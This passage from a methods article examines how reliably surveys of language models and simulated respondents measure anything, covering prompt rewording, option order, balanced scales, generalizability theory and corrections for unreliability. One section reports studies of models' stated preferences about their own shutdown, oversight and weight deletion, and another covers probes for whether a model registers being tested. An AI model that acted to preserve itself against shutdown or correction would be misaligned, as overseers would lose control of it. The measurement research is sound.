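The way researchers score a model's replies can also produce apparent changes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions that have correct answers, putting each question in 12 different prompt templates. When scoring relied on the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a percentage point when another model read the full reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

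Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. Their case is convincing for average accuracy, but answers to individual questions still varied. When they had people mark the replies to a sample of 50 questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 14% of the questions. Its average stayed almost the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. On a harder science test, the share of questions with such mixed results was 48%.

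Rigid scoring is less likely to explain the results from opinion surveys, where the model usually only has to name an option. Jung and colleagues checked 100 replies from each of their 17 models by hand and found that their software had read at least 98% of them correctly.

### The same reworded items for people and models

Jung and colleagues gave the same people both the original and the reworded version of each item, so their study can compare changes in people's answers with changes in models' answers. They used three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality. GPT-5 reworded each item. Two researchers, one with a background in psychology and one a native English speaker, reviewed the new wordings separately, then agreed on a final version.

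They recruited 150 people in the United States, with quotas for age and education because both are related to reading comprehension. Six failed an attention check, which left 144. The 17 models included two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments. Each model answered every item separately in five runs at its default temperature.

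Most models fell within the human range on all three questionnaires. The exceptions were all on the racism questionnaire, where Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B fell below the range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three and Centaur in one. That questionnaire has only eight items, so each changed answer lowers a respondent's consistency by 12.5 percentage points.

However, the human range was very wide. Llama 3.3 70B kept only 41% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire and still passed, so a person who changed 59% of their answers would not have counted as an outlier. This supports the claim that such a model is no less consistent than some people, but it doesn't show that the model is as consistent as an average person.

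Jung and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options and judged the models unreliable under this change. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% on sexism and 28% on racism. Two random answers on a six-point scale, like the one for the moral statements, would match 17% of the time. Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism questionnaire. A model that always picks the option in the same position would also change every answer, unless it picks the middle option, which stays in place when the order is reversed.

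But these were the worst cases. The averages over all 17 models, calculated from the scores that Jung and colleagues published, look quite different:

| Answers unchanged, average of 17 models | Items reworded | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 57% | 65% |
| Racism | 62% | 62% |
| Morality | 63% | 58% |

Overall, reversing the options changed about as many answers as rewording the items. On the sexism questionnaire, 11 of the 17 models were more consistent after the reversal than after the rewording. The models passed the rewording test and failed the reversal test mainly because Jung and colleagues judged rewording against the human range but expected almost no changes after the reversal. On the sexism questionnaire, Llama 3.3 70B passed the rewording test with 41% consistency but failed the reversal test with 76%.

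The 144 participants never saw the options in reverse, so we don't know how many of their answers they would have kept. They might well have kept far more than the models did. If they had kept 90%, the stronger models would be close to people on the sexism questionnaire, where Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% and Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%.

The reversal also shows a weakness in the rewording test. Rewording an item leaves the options in the same order, so a model that always chooses the second option will keep 100% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept 74% on the sexism questionnaire after the rewording, the joint highest score, but only 27% after the reversal. Its high score after the rewording may therefore reflect a tendency to choose certain positions more than a stable view of women. Researchers need both tests, and ideally a version that changes the wording and the order together.

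The rewording scores for people and models each contain some ordinary inconsistency as well. The participants answered both versions in one session, so memory may have raised their scores, and no group answered the original items twice to show how many answers would have changed anyway. For the models, a third test gives a rough idea. Jung and colleagues changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" at the end of the prompt, which is about as close to a plain repetition as an altered prompt can be. Most models kept 75% or more of their answers. Up to a quarter of a typical model's answers could therefore change with almost no change to the prompt, and some of what looks like sensitivity to wording must be random variation. (Consistency was also no guarantee of validity, since the questionnaire scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks.)

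### The same instructions for people and models

Li and colleagues compared people and models on a different task, labelling short texts. They asked how offensive each text was, on a five-label scale, or which emotion it expressed. They then changed the instructions in ways they expected to be neutral, such as capital letters or typing errors, and in ways they expected to matter, such as new labels, added definitions or a request to be careful.

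Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, so this was a split-ballot experiment. Ten people rated each text under each version, and five open models each gave 100 answers. Li and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of answers under the original and changed instructions. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

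By this measure, people seemed to change more than models, with an average distance of 0.32 against 0.22. But much of the human figure could be sampling error. Suppose 60% of all people would call a certain text offensive. If two groups of ten rate it under identical instructions, the number who call it offensive will differ between the groups 82% of the time, and the measure will register a difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models' figures, with 100 answers per version, contain much less of this error.

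They therefore put more weight on how much the distance depended on the particular change. It hardly varied for people (standard deviation 0.03) but varied more for models (0.14). This suggests that some changes affect models strongly and others almost not at all, whereas people are affected more evenly or hardly at all. The choice of changes exaggerates this contrast, though, because it guarantees a wide spread for models but not for people. Testing people is expensive, so Li and colleagues picked nine changes per task for the human study, six of them because they had the largest, middling or smallest effects on the models.

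To find out which changes affected people at all, they pooled the answers over all texts and ran a significance test for each change:

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: did people's answers shift? | Emotion: did people's answers shift? |
|---|---|---|
| New set of labels or numbers | Yes, in both versions tested | Yes |
| Labels in a different order | Yes, when reversed | No, when shuffled |
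| Typing error in a label | No | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| One conjunction replaced | No | No |
| Definitions added | Yes, for task and labels | No, for task only |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |
| "Be careful with your answer" | No | Yes |

New labels had the strongest effect on people in both tasks, and they also moved the models a great deal. One of the new scales was bound to shift answers somewhat, because it replaced five verbal labels with the numbers 1 to 7, and the two sets don't correspond one to one. The request to be careful affected people's emotion labels much more than the models'. Li and colleagues conclude that reversed labels and typing errors affect people less than models. The distances support this, but the table shows that people are still affected. Tests that treat every reaction to a typing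 error as un-human are therefore somewhat questionable, particularly if the error is in an answer option.

Eight of the 18 tests were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. But these results still call for some caution, because the tests treat all the answers as independent even though each participant rated 20 texts. One easily offended person can raise 20 ratings at once, which makes a difference between two groups look more certain than it is.

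The two human comparisons therefore measure different things. The comparison with reworded questionnaires counted changed answers but tested people on only one kind of change. The comparison with altered instructions tested many kinds but can show only that people's totals moved, not how many people would have answered differently. Neither had the same people answer with the options in both orders.

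### Instability on texts that divide people

Both studies measured how much answers changed overall, but which items they changed on also matters. A model whose answers change only where people disagree is easier to defend than one whose answers change on plain cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, examined this with 14 published political science studies in which researchers had sorted texts into two categories, for example by whether a campaign message was negative. They drew 100 texts from each study and wrote a codebook of sorting rules. The three of them and 13 models then applied it independently.

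The human coders' agreement ranged from very good on negative campaigning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87) to no better than chance on emotive rhetoric (−0.02). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, much as kappa does. For most models, small changes in the prompt altered the classification significantly more often on texts where the coders disagreed.

The models also disagreed with one another mainly on the texts that divided the three coders. We can measure their disagreement as the probability that two models picked at random, with the same model allowed twice, give different answers. This is 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of models that choose one category. On the tasks with better human agreement, it averaged 0.075 when all three coders agreed and 0.250 when they were split. The higher value is about what we would get if two of the 13 models disagreed with the other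 11. On the other tasks, the average rose from 0.085 to 0.239. The same texts also divided 165 people recruited online.

Nakamura and colleagues blame ambiguity in the texts and the rules, and they tested this on one of the studies by writing a clearer codebook. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed with the humans more. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Achen similarly argued that voters' unstable answers can be the fault of the question, but here the researchers could show it directly by improving the rules.

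The finding does not fully agree with the earlier result that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models were no more likely to change their answers when those answers were uncertain. The measures differ, since a question can divide people without making a model uncertain, and most of the 13 models are much newer. Classifying a text by a rule is also a different task from giving an opinion. People may disagree about abortion without finding the question ambiguous, so human disagreement on an attitude item is weaker evidence that the item causes a model's changing answers than disagreement on a classification item would be.

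## Random order, balanced items and averaging over wordings

Clearer questions remove only some response effects, so survey researchers also design questionnaires in which the remaining effects cancel out. They show the answer options in random order, mix positive and negative statements in one scale, or divide several wordings of a question among the respondents. These methods correct the average without making any single answer more trustworthy, and they work only if the average still reflects an opinion once the distortion is removed.

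### Random option order

Suppose 70% of the public oppose a proposal, and whichever option comes first gains five percentage points. A survey that lists "no" first will find 75% opposed, and one that lists "yes" first will find 65%. If a random half of the respondents gets each order, the result is 70%. Randomizing the order in this way assumes that most people would give the same answer in either order.

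A model that always picks the first option breaks this assumption. Its answers to a yes/no question look like those of a unanimous public when the option order is fixed. Randomizing the order makes it pick yes half the time and no half the time, which looks like an evenly divided public, even though its answers depend only on the order of the options.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. They measured the probability each model assigned to each option letter and averaged it over the possible orders of the options. All 43 models had a substantial bias towards the letter "A", even when the researchers moved "A" to another place in the list.

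The researchers measured the spread of a model's answers by their entropy, scaled so that 0 means every answer falls on one option and 1 means the answers are spread evenly. A yes-or-no question that splits 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47. Among Americans, entropy varies greatly from question to question. The population divides almost evenly by sex, but most people say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. After averaging over the orders of the answer options, the researchers found that base models of every size had an entropy of about 1 on every question. Nearly all the apparent differences between these models had come from their tendencies to pick certain letters and positions.

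This result undermined earlier claims about whose opinions models share. A model that spreads its answers evenly will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. Researchers had found that base models were closest to lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. In the surveys they used, these income, ideological and religious groups had the most evenly spread answers.

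A model has no sex or income, so an even split is a good answer to the census questions if nobody has told the model to play a person. But a model could have preferences on the roughly 1,500 American and 2,300 international opinion questions where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found the link between how evenly a group's answers are spread and how closely models appear to match that group.

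Instruction-tuned models gave answers that varied more from question to question but were generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Averaging can also make a real preference look weaker. Suppose a model would choose "no" 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) if position had no effect, but putting an option first multiplies its odds by 50. When "no" comes first, its odds are 150 to 1 and the model picks it 99% of the time. When "no" comes last, its odds are 3 to 50 and the model picks it 6% of the time. The average is about 52%, which removes the position bias but also hides almost all of the preference. A researcher who can see the probabilities could recover the original 3 to 1 by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. This works only if position always multiplies the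 odds by the same factor.

When a commercial service returns only text, as many do, changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. Models remain biased even when researchers warn them about the shuffling or have them reason step by step. *GYROval* also describes an experiment in which removing the letters and scoring the options' own words cut a measure of GPT-3.5's bias from 5.5 to 1.0. No standard adjustment would suit every model. In *SCOPE* (2025), which compared eight model versions on four-option questions, the ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the third.

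Some later models come closer to meeting the assumption. For the steadiest models in Jung and colleagues' reversal test, an average over orders would retain most of their answers in each order. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports a main result of 0.570 with the options in their usual order and 0.584 with them reversed.

A total can stay steady even when individual answers change, as it can with people. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which a model could answer a question or decline to. Using one fixed arrangement of the options instead of averaging over positions changed the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, changing only the positions of the options changed whether the model answered.

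Some simulated respondents still react strongly to order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of simulated demographic groups by about 0.20, with answers scored from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore reversed the scale for half of each group's answers. This balances the average but makes the group look more diverse than it is. If the order moves half the answers up by 0.10 and the other half down by 0.10, it adds 0.01 to their variance, which a researcher could mistake for disagreement between people.

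Researchers have to compare the answers in each order before averaging them, because a model that always picks the first option can produce the same average as a divided public.

### Scales with positive and negative items

A balanced scale cancels out acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Half of its statements express the trait, such as "I am talkative", and half express the opposite, such as "I am quiet". Let T be the respondent's real position and b the amount by which they lean towards agreeing. They score T + b on the positive items. On the negative items, agreeing lowers the trait score, so they score T − b once the researcher has reversed the scores. With equal numbers of each, the average is T.

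The method assumes that b is the same for both kinds of item and that it doesn't push answers past the end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone with T = 4.5 and b = 1 can't score 5.5 on the positive items, so they score 5. They score 3.5 on the negative items, and their average is 4.25 instead of 4.5. These assumptions are tolerable for people because the bias is usually moderate. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10%.

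Models can lean the other way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study by Braun that asked models 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that they leaned towards "no" in English. In the paper's own tests of current models, some leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A balanced scale can correct for either bias, since b can be negative, but it can't measure T where there is none, as in Sühr and colleagues' example of the model that answers 4 to everything.

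*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models twice on a range of psychological questionnaires, once using only the positive items and once using only the negative ones. If a questionnaire measures a trait, the two profiles should nearly coincide, but the gap between them is twice the size of b. The paper concludes that response bias, more than any underlying trait, accounts for the apparent consistency of the models' answers.

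Negative items often contain words such as "not", which models handle unreliably, so the gap might have arisen only because the models misread them. The researchers checked this on a 300-item personality questionnaire by leaving out the negative items that contained a negation. The correlations between positive and negative items changed by no more than 0.08. Another of their questionnaires, on impulsiveness, has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items.

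A balanced scale is therefore more useful for models as a test than as a correction. Researchers should report scores on the positive and negative items separately, because two models can both average 3 when one chose the midpoint throughout and the other agreed with every item. Another correction estimates the model's lean toward yes by giving it an input with no content and recording how often it answers yes. The researcher then divides this lean out of the real answers, which again requires access to the model's probabilities.

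### Several wordings and the Spearman-Brown formula

Few people would answer ten versions of one question, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. Survey researchers therefore usually give each version to a different part of the sample. They assume that the versions mean the same thing and that their wordings shift answers randomly, in no common direction, so the shifts cancel out on average. Writing versions that mean the same thing is as hard when surveying models as when surveying people, but a model can answer every version in a fresh session, without seeing its earlier answers.

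In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the researcher wrote 6 to 20 versions of each World Values Survey question and combined the answers into one distribution. Some models answered differently even when the change didn't affect the meaning, such as whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z.

Repeating one wording is no substitute for averaging over several. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same 30 simulated employees the same questionnaire twice, the average answers to its items differed by 0.05 points. When they switched between Lithuanian and English, the difference was 0.26 points, about five times as large. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that when models grade texts, repeated grading with a fixed instruction measures only the randomness of the output.

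A company might show two groups of simulated customers different advertisements and find a significant difference that appears only with the particular prompt wording it used. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test for such experiments that accounts for variation between wordings.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much an average over several wordings helps. Let V be the variance of the real differences and N the variance of the error with one wording. The reliability with one wording is ρ₁ = V / (V + N). Averaging K wordings with independent errors divides N by K and leaves V alone:

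ρ_K = V / (V + N/K) = K × ρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ₁)

The formula can also be turned round to find how many wordings a researcher needs for a target reliability:

K = ρ_K × (1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁ × (1 − ρ_K))

If a single wording has a reliability of 0.50, averaging over four wordings is enough to reach 0.80, but if it has a reliability of 0.20, it takes 16. The same arithmetic makes a scale of many items more reliable than a single question.

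### Generalizability theory

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one quantity, so it can't show whether a researcher should add wordings, items or repetitions. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and his colleagues published a more general method called generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores among its sources, such as the model, the wording, the item and the repetition. Each source's share is called a variance component, and each condition that a researcher could have chosen differently is called a facet.

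Take several models that answer under several wordings. There are three components. The models may differ from one another on average, and some wordings may produce higher scores from every model. There is also an interaction, which appears when a wording raises one model's score and lowers another's. (With a single answer in each cell, the interaction also includes random noise.) For a comparison between models, the generalizability coefficient with n wordings is

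G = Var(model) / (Var(model) + Var(model × wording) / n)

The component for wording alone is missing because a wording that adds half a point to every model's score doesn't change their order. But if a researcher wants to measure how sexist each model's answers are, not just rank the models, that half point is an error too. The "absolute" coefficient therefore adds Var(wording) / n to the denominator. Suppose the components are 0.50 for models, 0.30 for wordings and 0.20 for the interaction. With one wording, the coefficient is 0.71 for ranking the models and 0.50 for their actual scores. With four wordings, the coefficients are 0.91 and 0.80.

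### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this method to models' stated preferences about their own treatment. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they had used different models, different outcomes and different ways of asking. Hung gave eight models the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. He presented each outcome through five "instruments", meaning prompt formats for drawing out a preference, with five repetitions:

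- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a game in which the model collects points until a stated cost, described in numbers, becomes too high
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words
- a request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request to predict its own choice

These were own-voice answers, and what Hung wanted to measure was each model's profile, the pattern of its scores across the 15 outcomes. He found these variance components:

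| Source of variance | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models accept some outcomes more readily than others | 0.1883 |
| Model × outcome | Models differ, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 |
| Instrument × outcome | An instrument changes the order for all models | 0.3124 |
| Model × instrument × outcome | An instrument changes the order differently for each model | 0.1963 |
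| Repetition | Answers differ between identical runs | 0.3279 |

Only two of these components distinguish one model's profile from another's once repetition is left out. They add up to 0.2242, and the part that depends on the instrument is

0.1963 / 0.2242 = 87.6%

The remaining 12.4% would persist if the instrument changed. Hung checked whether the method alone could attribute such a large share to the instrument, using 200 artificial datasets in which the instrument had no effect. The average share was 27.8% and the highest was 44.2%, so the method inflates the figure, but not nearly enough to explain the result.

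To find the coefficient for the whole design, we divide the instrument component by 5 and the repetition component by 25, because each average covers five instruments with five runs each:

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 = 0.348

With one instrument and one run, the coefficient is only 0.051. More runs would help very little. Even with endless repetition, five instruments could not get above 0.42, since 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5) is 0.415. To reach 0.80 with five runs per instrument, the error must fall to a quarter of the 0.0279, so the number of instruments is

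4 × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / 0.0279 = 37.5

or 38 in practice. That is a long way from the four families of instrument that Hung counted in earlier research.

The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, where by the same arithmetic three instruments would have been enough to reach 0.80, and 0.305 for shutdown, where 46 would be needed. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights (its learned parameters) and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, Hung found no difference between models that he could distinguish from noise.

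### How far to trust the figure of 38

Hung did the work in a short research sprint and left parts of the plan unfinished, including a behavioural task. The calculation requires a score in every cell, so he excluded the three of the eight models that had gaps, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3. The 87.6% therefore describes five models. Claude's absence matters because its developer, Anthropic, has promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. In the exchange-rate task, Claude answered zero to every item that could be scored.

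The instruments also have no common unit, since one measures a threshold in a points game and another a rate of exchange, so Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. This removes any general difference between models or instruments, and it can magnify trivial differences. Gemini gave zero for 96% of the exchange rates, and standardising stretches its few other answers until its scores vary as much as a full set of distinct preferences. Hung's checks suggest that standardising didn't produce the result, because the share stayed above 78% when he left out any one model and above 81% when he left out any one instrument.

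The number of instruments is much less certain than the share, which ranged from 77.7% to 93.4% across all of Hung's checks. If we ignore the noise between repetitions, the number needed to reach 0.80 is four times the ratio of the unstable part to the stable part. This is 28 instruments for the main estimate, 14 for the lowest share and 57 for the highest. Hung's finding that more than a handful of instruments would be needed is quite secure, but 38 is only a rough guide.

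Hung's instruments set different tasks, and he kept the wording of each one fixed, so the 38 should not be read as paraphrases either. The forced choice and the self-prediction gave almost identical profiles, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two points games correlated at 0.86. But the correlations between the forced choice and the games were 0.01 and −0.29. Thirty more versions of the forced choice would probably agree closely with one another and still miss what the other tasks measure.

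### How many wordings are enough

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives more encouraging figures for questions with correct answers. Li and Ni tested 15 open models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question under 32 prompt configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and either no solved examples or two. For each model, they estimated how reliably its right and wrong answers show which questions are hard for it. The reliability was at most 0.65 with one configuration, but with the average of all 32 it was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

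The last column below applies the Spearman-Brown formula to their rounded figures:

| Model | One configuration | Average of 32 | Needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 23 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.04 | 0.54 | About 100 |

SmolLM2-135M got 25% of the four-option questions right, the same as guessing would produce. The formula suggests that about 100 configurations would give it a reliable score, but the stable part of that score would presumably reflect a bias toward certain letters or words more than any knowledge of science. Li and Ni write, "Averaging cannot create item signal." The same applies to the base models that answered census questions evenly.

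Hung's coefficient for one instrument is far lower than these figures, but Li and Ni asked whether one model's results distinguish hard questions from easy ones, while Hung asked whether the profiles distinguish one model from another. Hung's variance components can also be used to calculate reliability within a single model. For a single model's ranking of the outcomes, the variance that all models share also counts as signal, so the stable variance is 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. The two instrument components add up to 0.5087. Without noise from repetition, the reliability of one instrument is then 0.2162 / 0.7249, or about 0.30, and ten instruments would be enough for 0.80. It is therefore considerably easier to find out what a model seems to prefer than how its preferences differ from those of other models, many of which have similar preferences.

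Using more wordings helps most when models react differently to each wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives an extreme example. Some researchers look for internal signs that a model registers being tested by comparing its activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that don't. Noël tried 36 such pairs on four sizes of one model. Depending on the pair, larger models appeared to register tests much more or much less than smaller ones, and the correlation with model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 among three of the pairs. With one pair and one set of test items, the coefficient for comparing models was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541.

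More items are needed when the differences between models depend on which items they answer. Twenty paraphrases of an eight-item racism scale can show how a model responds to those eight statements, but not how it would respond to the many others the scale could have contained. Adding items also helps more than adding paraphrases when wording hardly matters. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used a plain prompt, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one adding background material, and found that the choice of prompt accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources.

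Adding models doesn't normally make any model's score more reliable, but it gives a better estimate of how much models differ, which a researcher needs before a reliability coefficient means much. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, combined four safety tests of six models and found a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That range is so wide that the score could be worthless or very good. With only six models to compare, more wordings of the same tests would probably do little to narrow the interval.

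The exception is when models code texts. The researcher then wants to distinguish the texts, and a second model helps as a second human coder would. For this kind of work, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding separately how many wordings, repeated runs and models to use.

Some conditions should not be averaged over. Li and Ni average over a condition only if the reported result doesn't name it and any version could replace any other. The wording of an instruction passes this test, but the number of solved examples doesn't, because researchers report it as part of the result. In their data, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. By this rule, a researcher who wants to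 know both how a model chooses and how it sets prices should report results for each of Hung's instruments separately rather than build 38 of them.

Averaging simulated respondents' answers over several wordings is sensible if the researcher wants only the average opinion of a group. But if each simulated person has a realistic reliability of 0.70 with one wording, averaging four wordings raises it to 0.90, which is too high for a simulated panel.

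## Correcting for unreliable answers and scoring against a human ceiling

Averaging over wordings reduces random error but requires more answers. Researchers who can't collect more can instead estimate how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained any error, using a method that the English psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. This correction matters for simulated respondents because people's inconsistency limits how well anything can predict their answers. It would be unfair to mark a simulation down for missing an answer that the person wouldn't have repeated.

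### Spearman's correction

Suppose that two questionnaires give each person the scores X and Y. Each score is a true score plus error, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which comes entirely from the true scores Tx and Ty:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Tx, Ty)

But the errors do widen the spread of each score. Reliability, ρ, is the true scores' share of the observed variance, so the standard deviation of Tx is √ρx times that of X, and the same goes for Y. Dividing the covariance by these smaller standard deviations gives

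true correlation = observed correlation / √(ρx × ρy)

If two scales correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the estimated true correlation is 0.30 / √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.43. The weakening from 0.43 to 0.30 is called attenuation.

The accuracy of the corrected correlation depends on the accuracy of the reliability estimates. If the second scale's reliability were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same observed correlation would be corrected to 0.61. Small samples can produce corrected correlations above 1. The measurement errors on the two scales also have to be independent. If a tendency to agree with everything raises people's scores on both scales, it inflates the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

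### Raw accuracy and the 85% headline

In Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans, simulations that used a person's interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of that person's answers to the General Social Survey. When people retook the survey themselves, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

A 2024 version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, became known for a figure of 85%. This was a "normalised" accuracy, the simulations' accuracy divided by the people's own retest agreement. It is easy to misread as meaning that the simulations got 85% of the answers right. The table applies the same division to the 2026 results:

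| Method of prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Qwen model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |

A method that uses no information about the individual therefore gets 75%. The ratio looks high because it is measured from zero, and nobody would score zero on these questions. We could instead measure from 59.3%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The interview simulation, whose ratio is 87%, then covers half the distance to the retest figure. The combined simulation covers two thirds, and the demographic simulation covers about a twentieth.

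The 2026 version reports the raw accuracy alongside the retest agreement, without dividing one by the other. For questions with ordered options and yes-or-no questions, it also reports polychoric correlations, which treat each answer as a rough measure of a continuous opinion. Park and colleagues correct these correlations for unreliability in both the people's answers, using the two-week retest, and the simulations' answers, using a repeat run. The correction raises the correlation between the combined simulations and the people from 0.64 to 0.74 on the ordered questions and from 0.76 to 0.82 on the yes-or-no questions.

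Nearly all of the increase from 0.64 to 0.74 comes from correcting for human inconsistency, because the simulations hardly changed their answers between runs. Dividing 0.64 by the square root of 0.76, the human retest correlation, gives 0.73. By this estimate, the simulations capture roughly 55% of the variance in people's underlying positions on the ordered questions (0.74 squared), so human inconsistency explains only a small part of what they miss.

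The corrected figure could be somewhat too low. The two-week correlations were on average 0.08 higher than the reliabilities from the survey's own panels. If the ordered questions' true reliability were also 0.08 lower, the corrected correlation would be about 0.78.

On the personality test, the correction raises the correlation for the combined simulations only from 0.86 to 0.88, because the within-person retest correlation is already 0.95. The interview and survey simulations both reach 0.85, although the interview simulations have a larger average error, 0.57 against 0.49 on a five-point scale. Spearman's correction can't detect or fix this kind of error, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall.

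### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

Dividing by retest agreement underestimates the best score anyone could get. A person's second answer contains random variation of its own, so someone who knew what each person usually says could predict the first answer better than the second answer does.

Suppose that every question has two options and that everybody gives their usual answer with the same probability p, independently each time. Two answers match if both are the usual one or neither is:

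p² + (1 − p)² = 0.795

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.795 − 1)) / 2 = 0.88

A perfect predictor, who always names the usual answer, would match 88% of the recorded answers. Its normalised accuracy would be about 111%.

This result assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent. If the public is instead like Converse's, with 59% of people always giving the same answer and 41% choosing between two options at random, people still repeat 79.5% of their answers. The best predictor gets the consistent 59% right and half of the rest, which is also 79.5%, so the ceiling equals the retest agreement. On two-option questions with independent answers, the ceiling must lie between these two cases. With more options it can't exceed √0.795, or 89%, because the chance of giving the usual answer twice can't exceed the chance of giving the same answer twice, whichever it is. If memory has raised the retest agreement, the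 ceiling may be lower than all these figures.

Retest agreement is the right target for a simulated person whose answers should vary as the real person's do, since a perfect copy would match 79.5% of the recorded answers, not 88%. In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of individuals, Brunet (2026) argues that the copy should match the whole distribution of a person's possible answers. On this view, the best copy's answers differ from the person's as often, and in the same ways, as the person's own answers would have differed on another occasion.

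Asking for probabilities instead of single answers removes much of the conflict between predicting people and imitating them. Park and colleagues had the simulations of 200 participants state a probability for each option, and scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. If a person says yes 88% of the time, a forecast of 88% has an expected squared error of 0.106, while a forecast of 100% has an expected squared error of 0.12. The forecaster does best by stating the person's real probabilities, which a faithful copy also needs.

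For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, √ρ. A predictor that matched everyone's true score exactly would correlate with their observed answers at √ρ, since only the observed answers contain error. At a reliability of 0.76, the ceiling is 0.87. The simulations in Park and colleagues' study, with an uncorrected correlation of 0.64, are therefore 0.23 short of the ceiling, although comparing them with the retest correlation of 0.76 would suggest a gap of only 0.12.

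Average errors also need correcting, because the difference between two answers contains the error of both. If the errors follow a bell curve, people's average retest difference is √2 times the average error of a perfect predictor. On the personality test, people's trait scores moved by an average of 0.30 points between rounds, which implies a minimum error of about 0.21. The best simulation from a prompt had an error of 0.47. In the economic games, scored from 0 to 1, the retest difference was 0.21, which implies a minimum of about 0.15. The simulations' errors were 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as assigning everybody the sample mean (0.28). The 0.15 is only a rough guide, because many people in the games choose round amounts or all or nothing, which makes bell-shaped errors a doubtful assumption.

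### The dispute over exaggerated correlations

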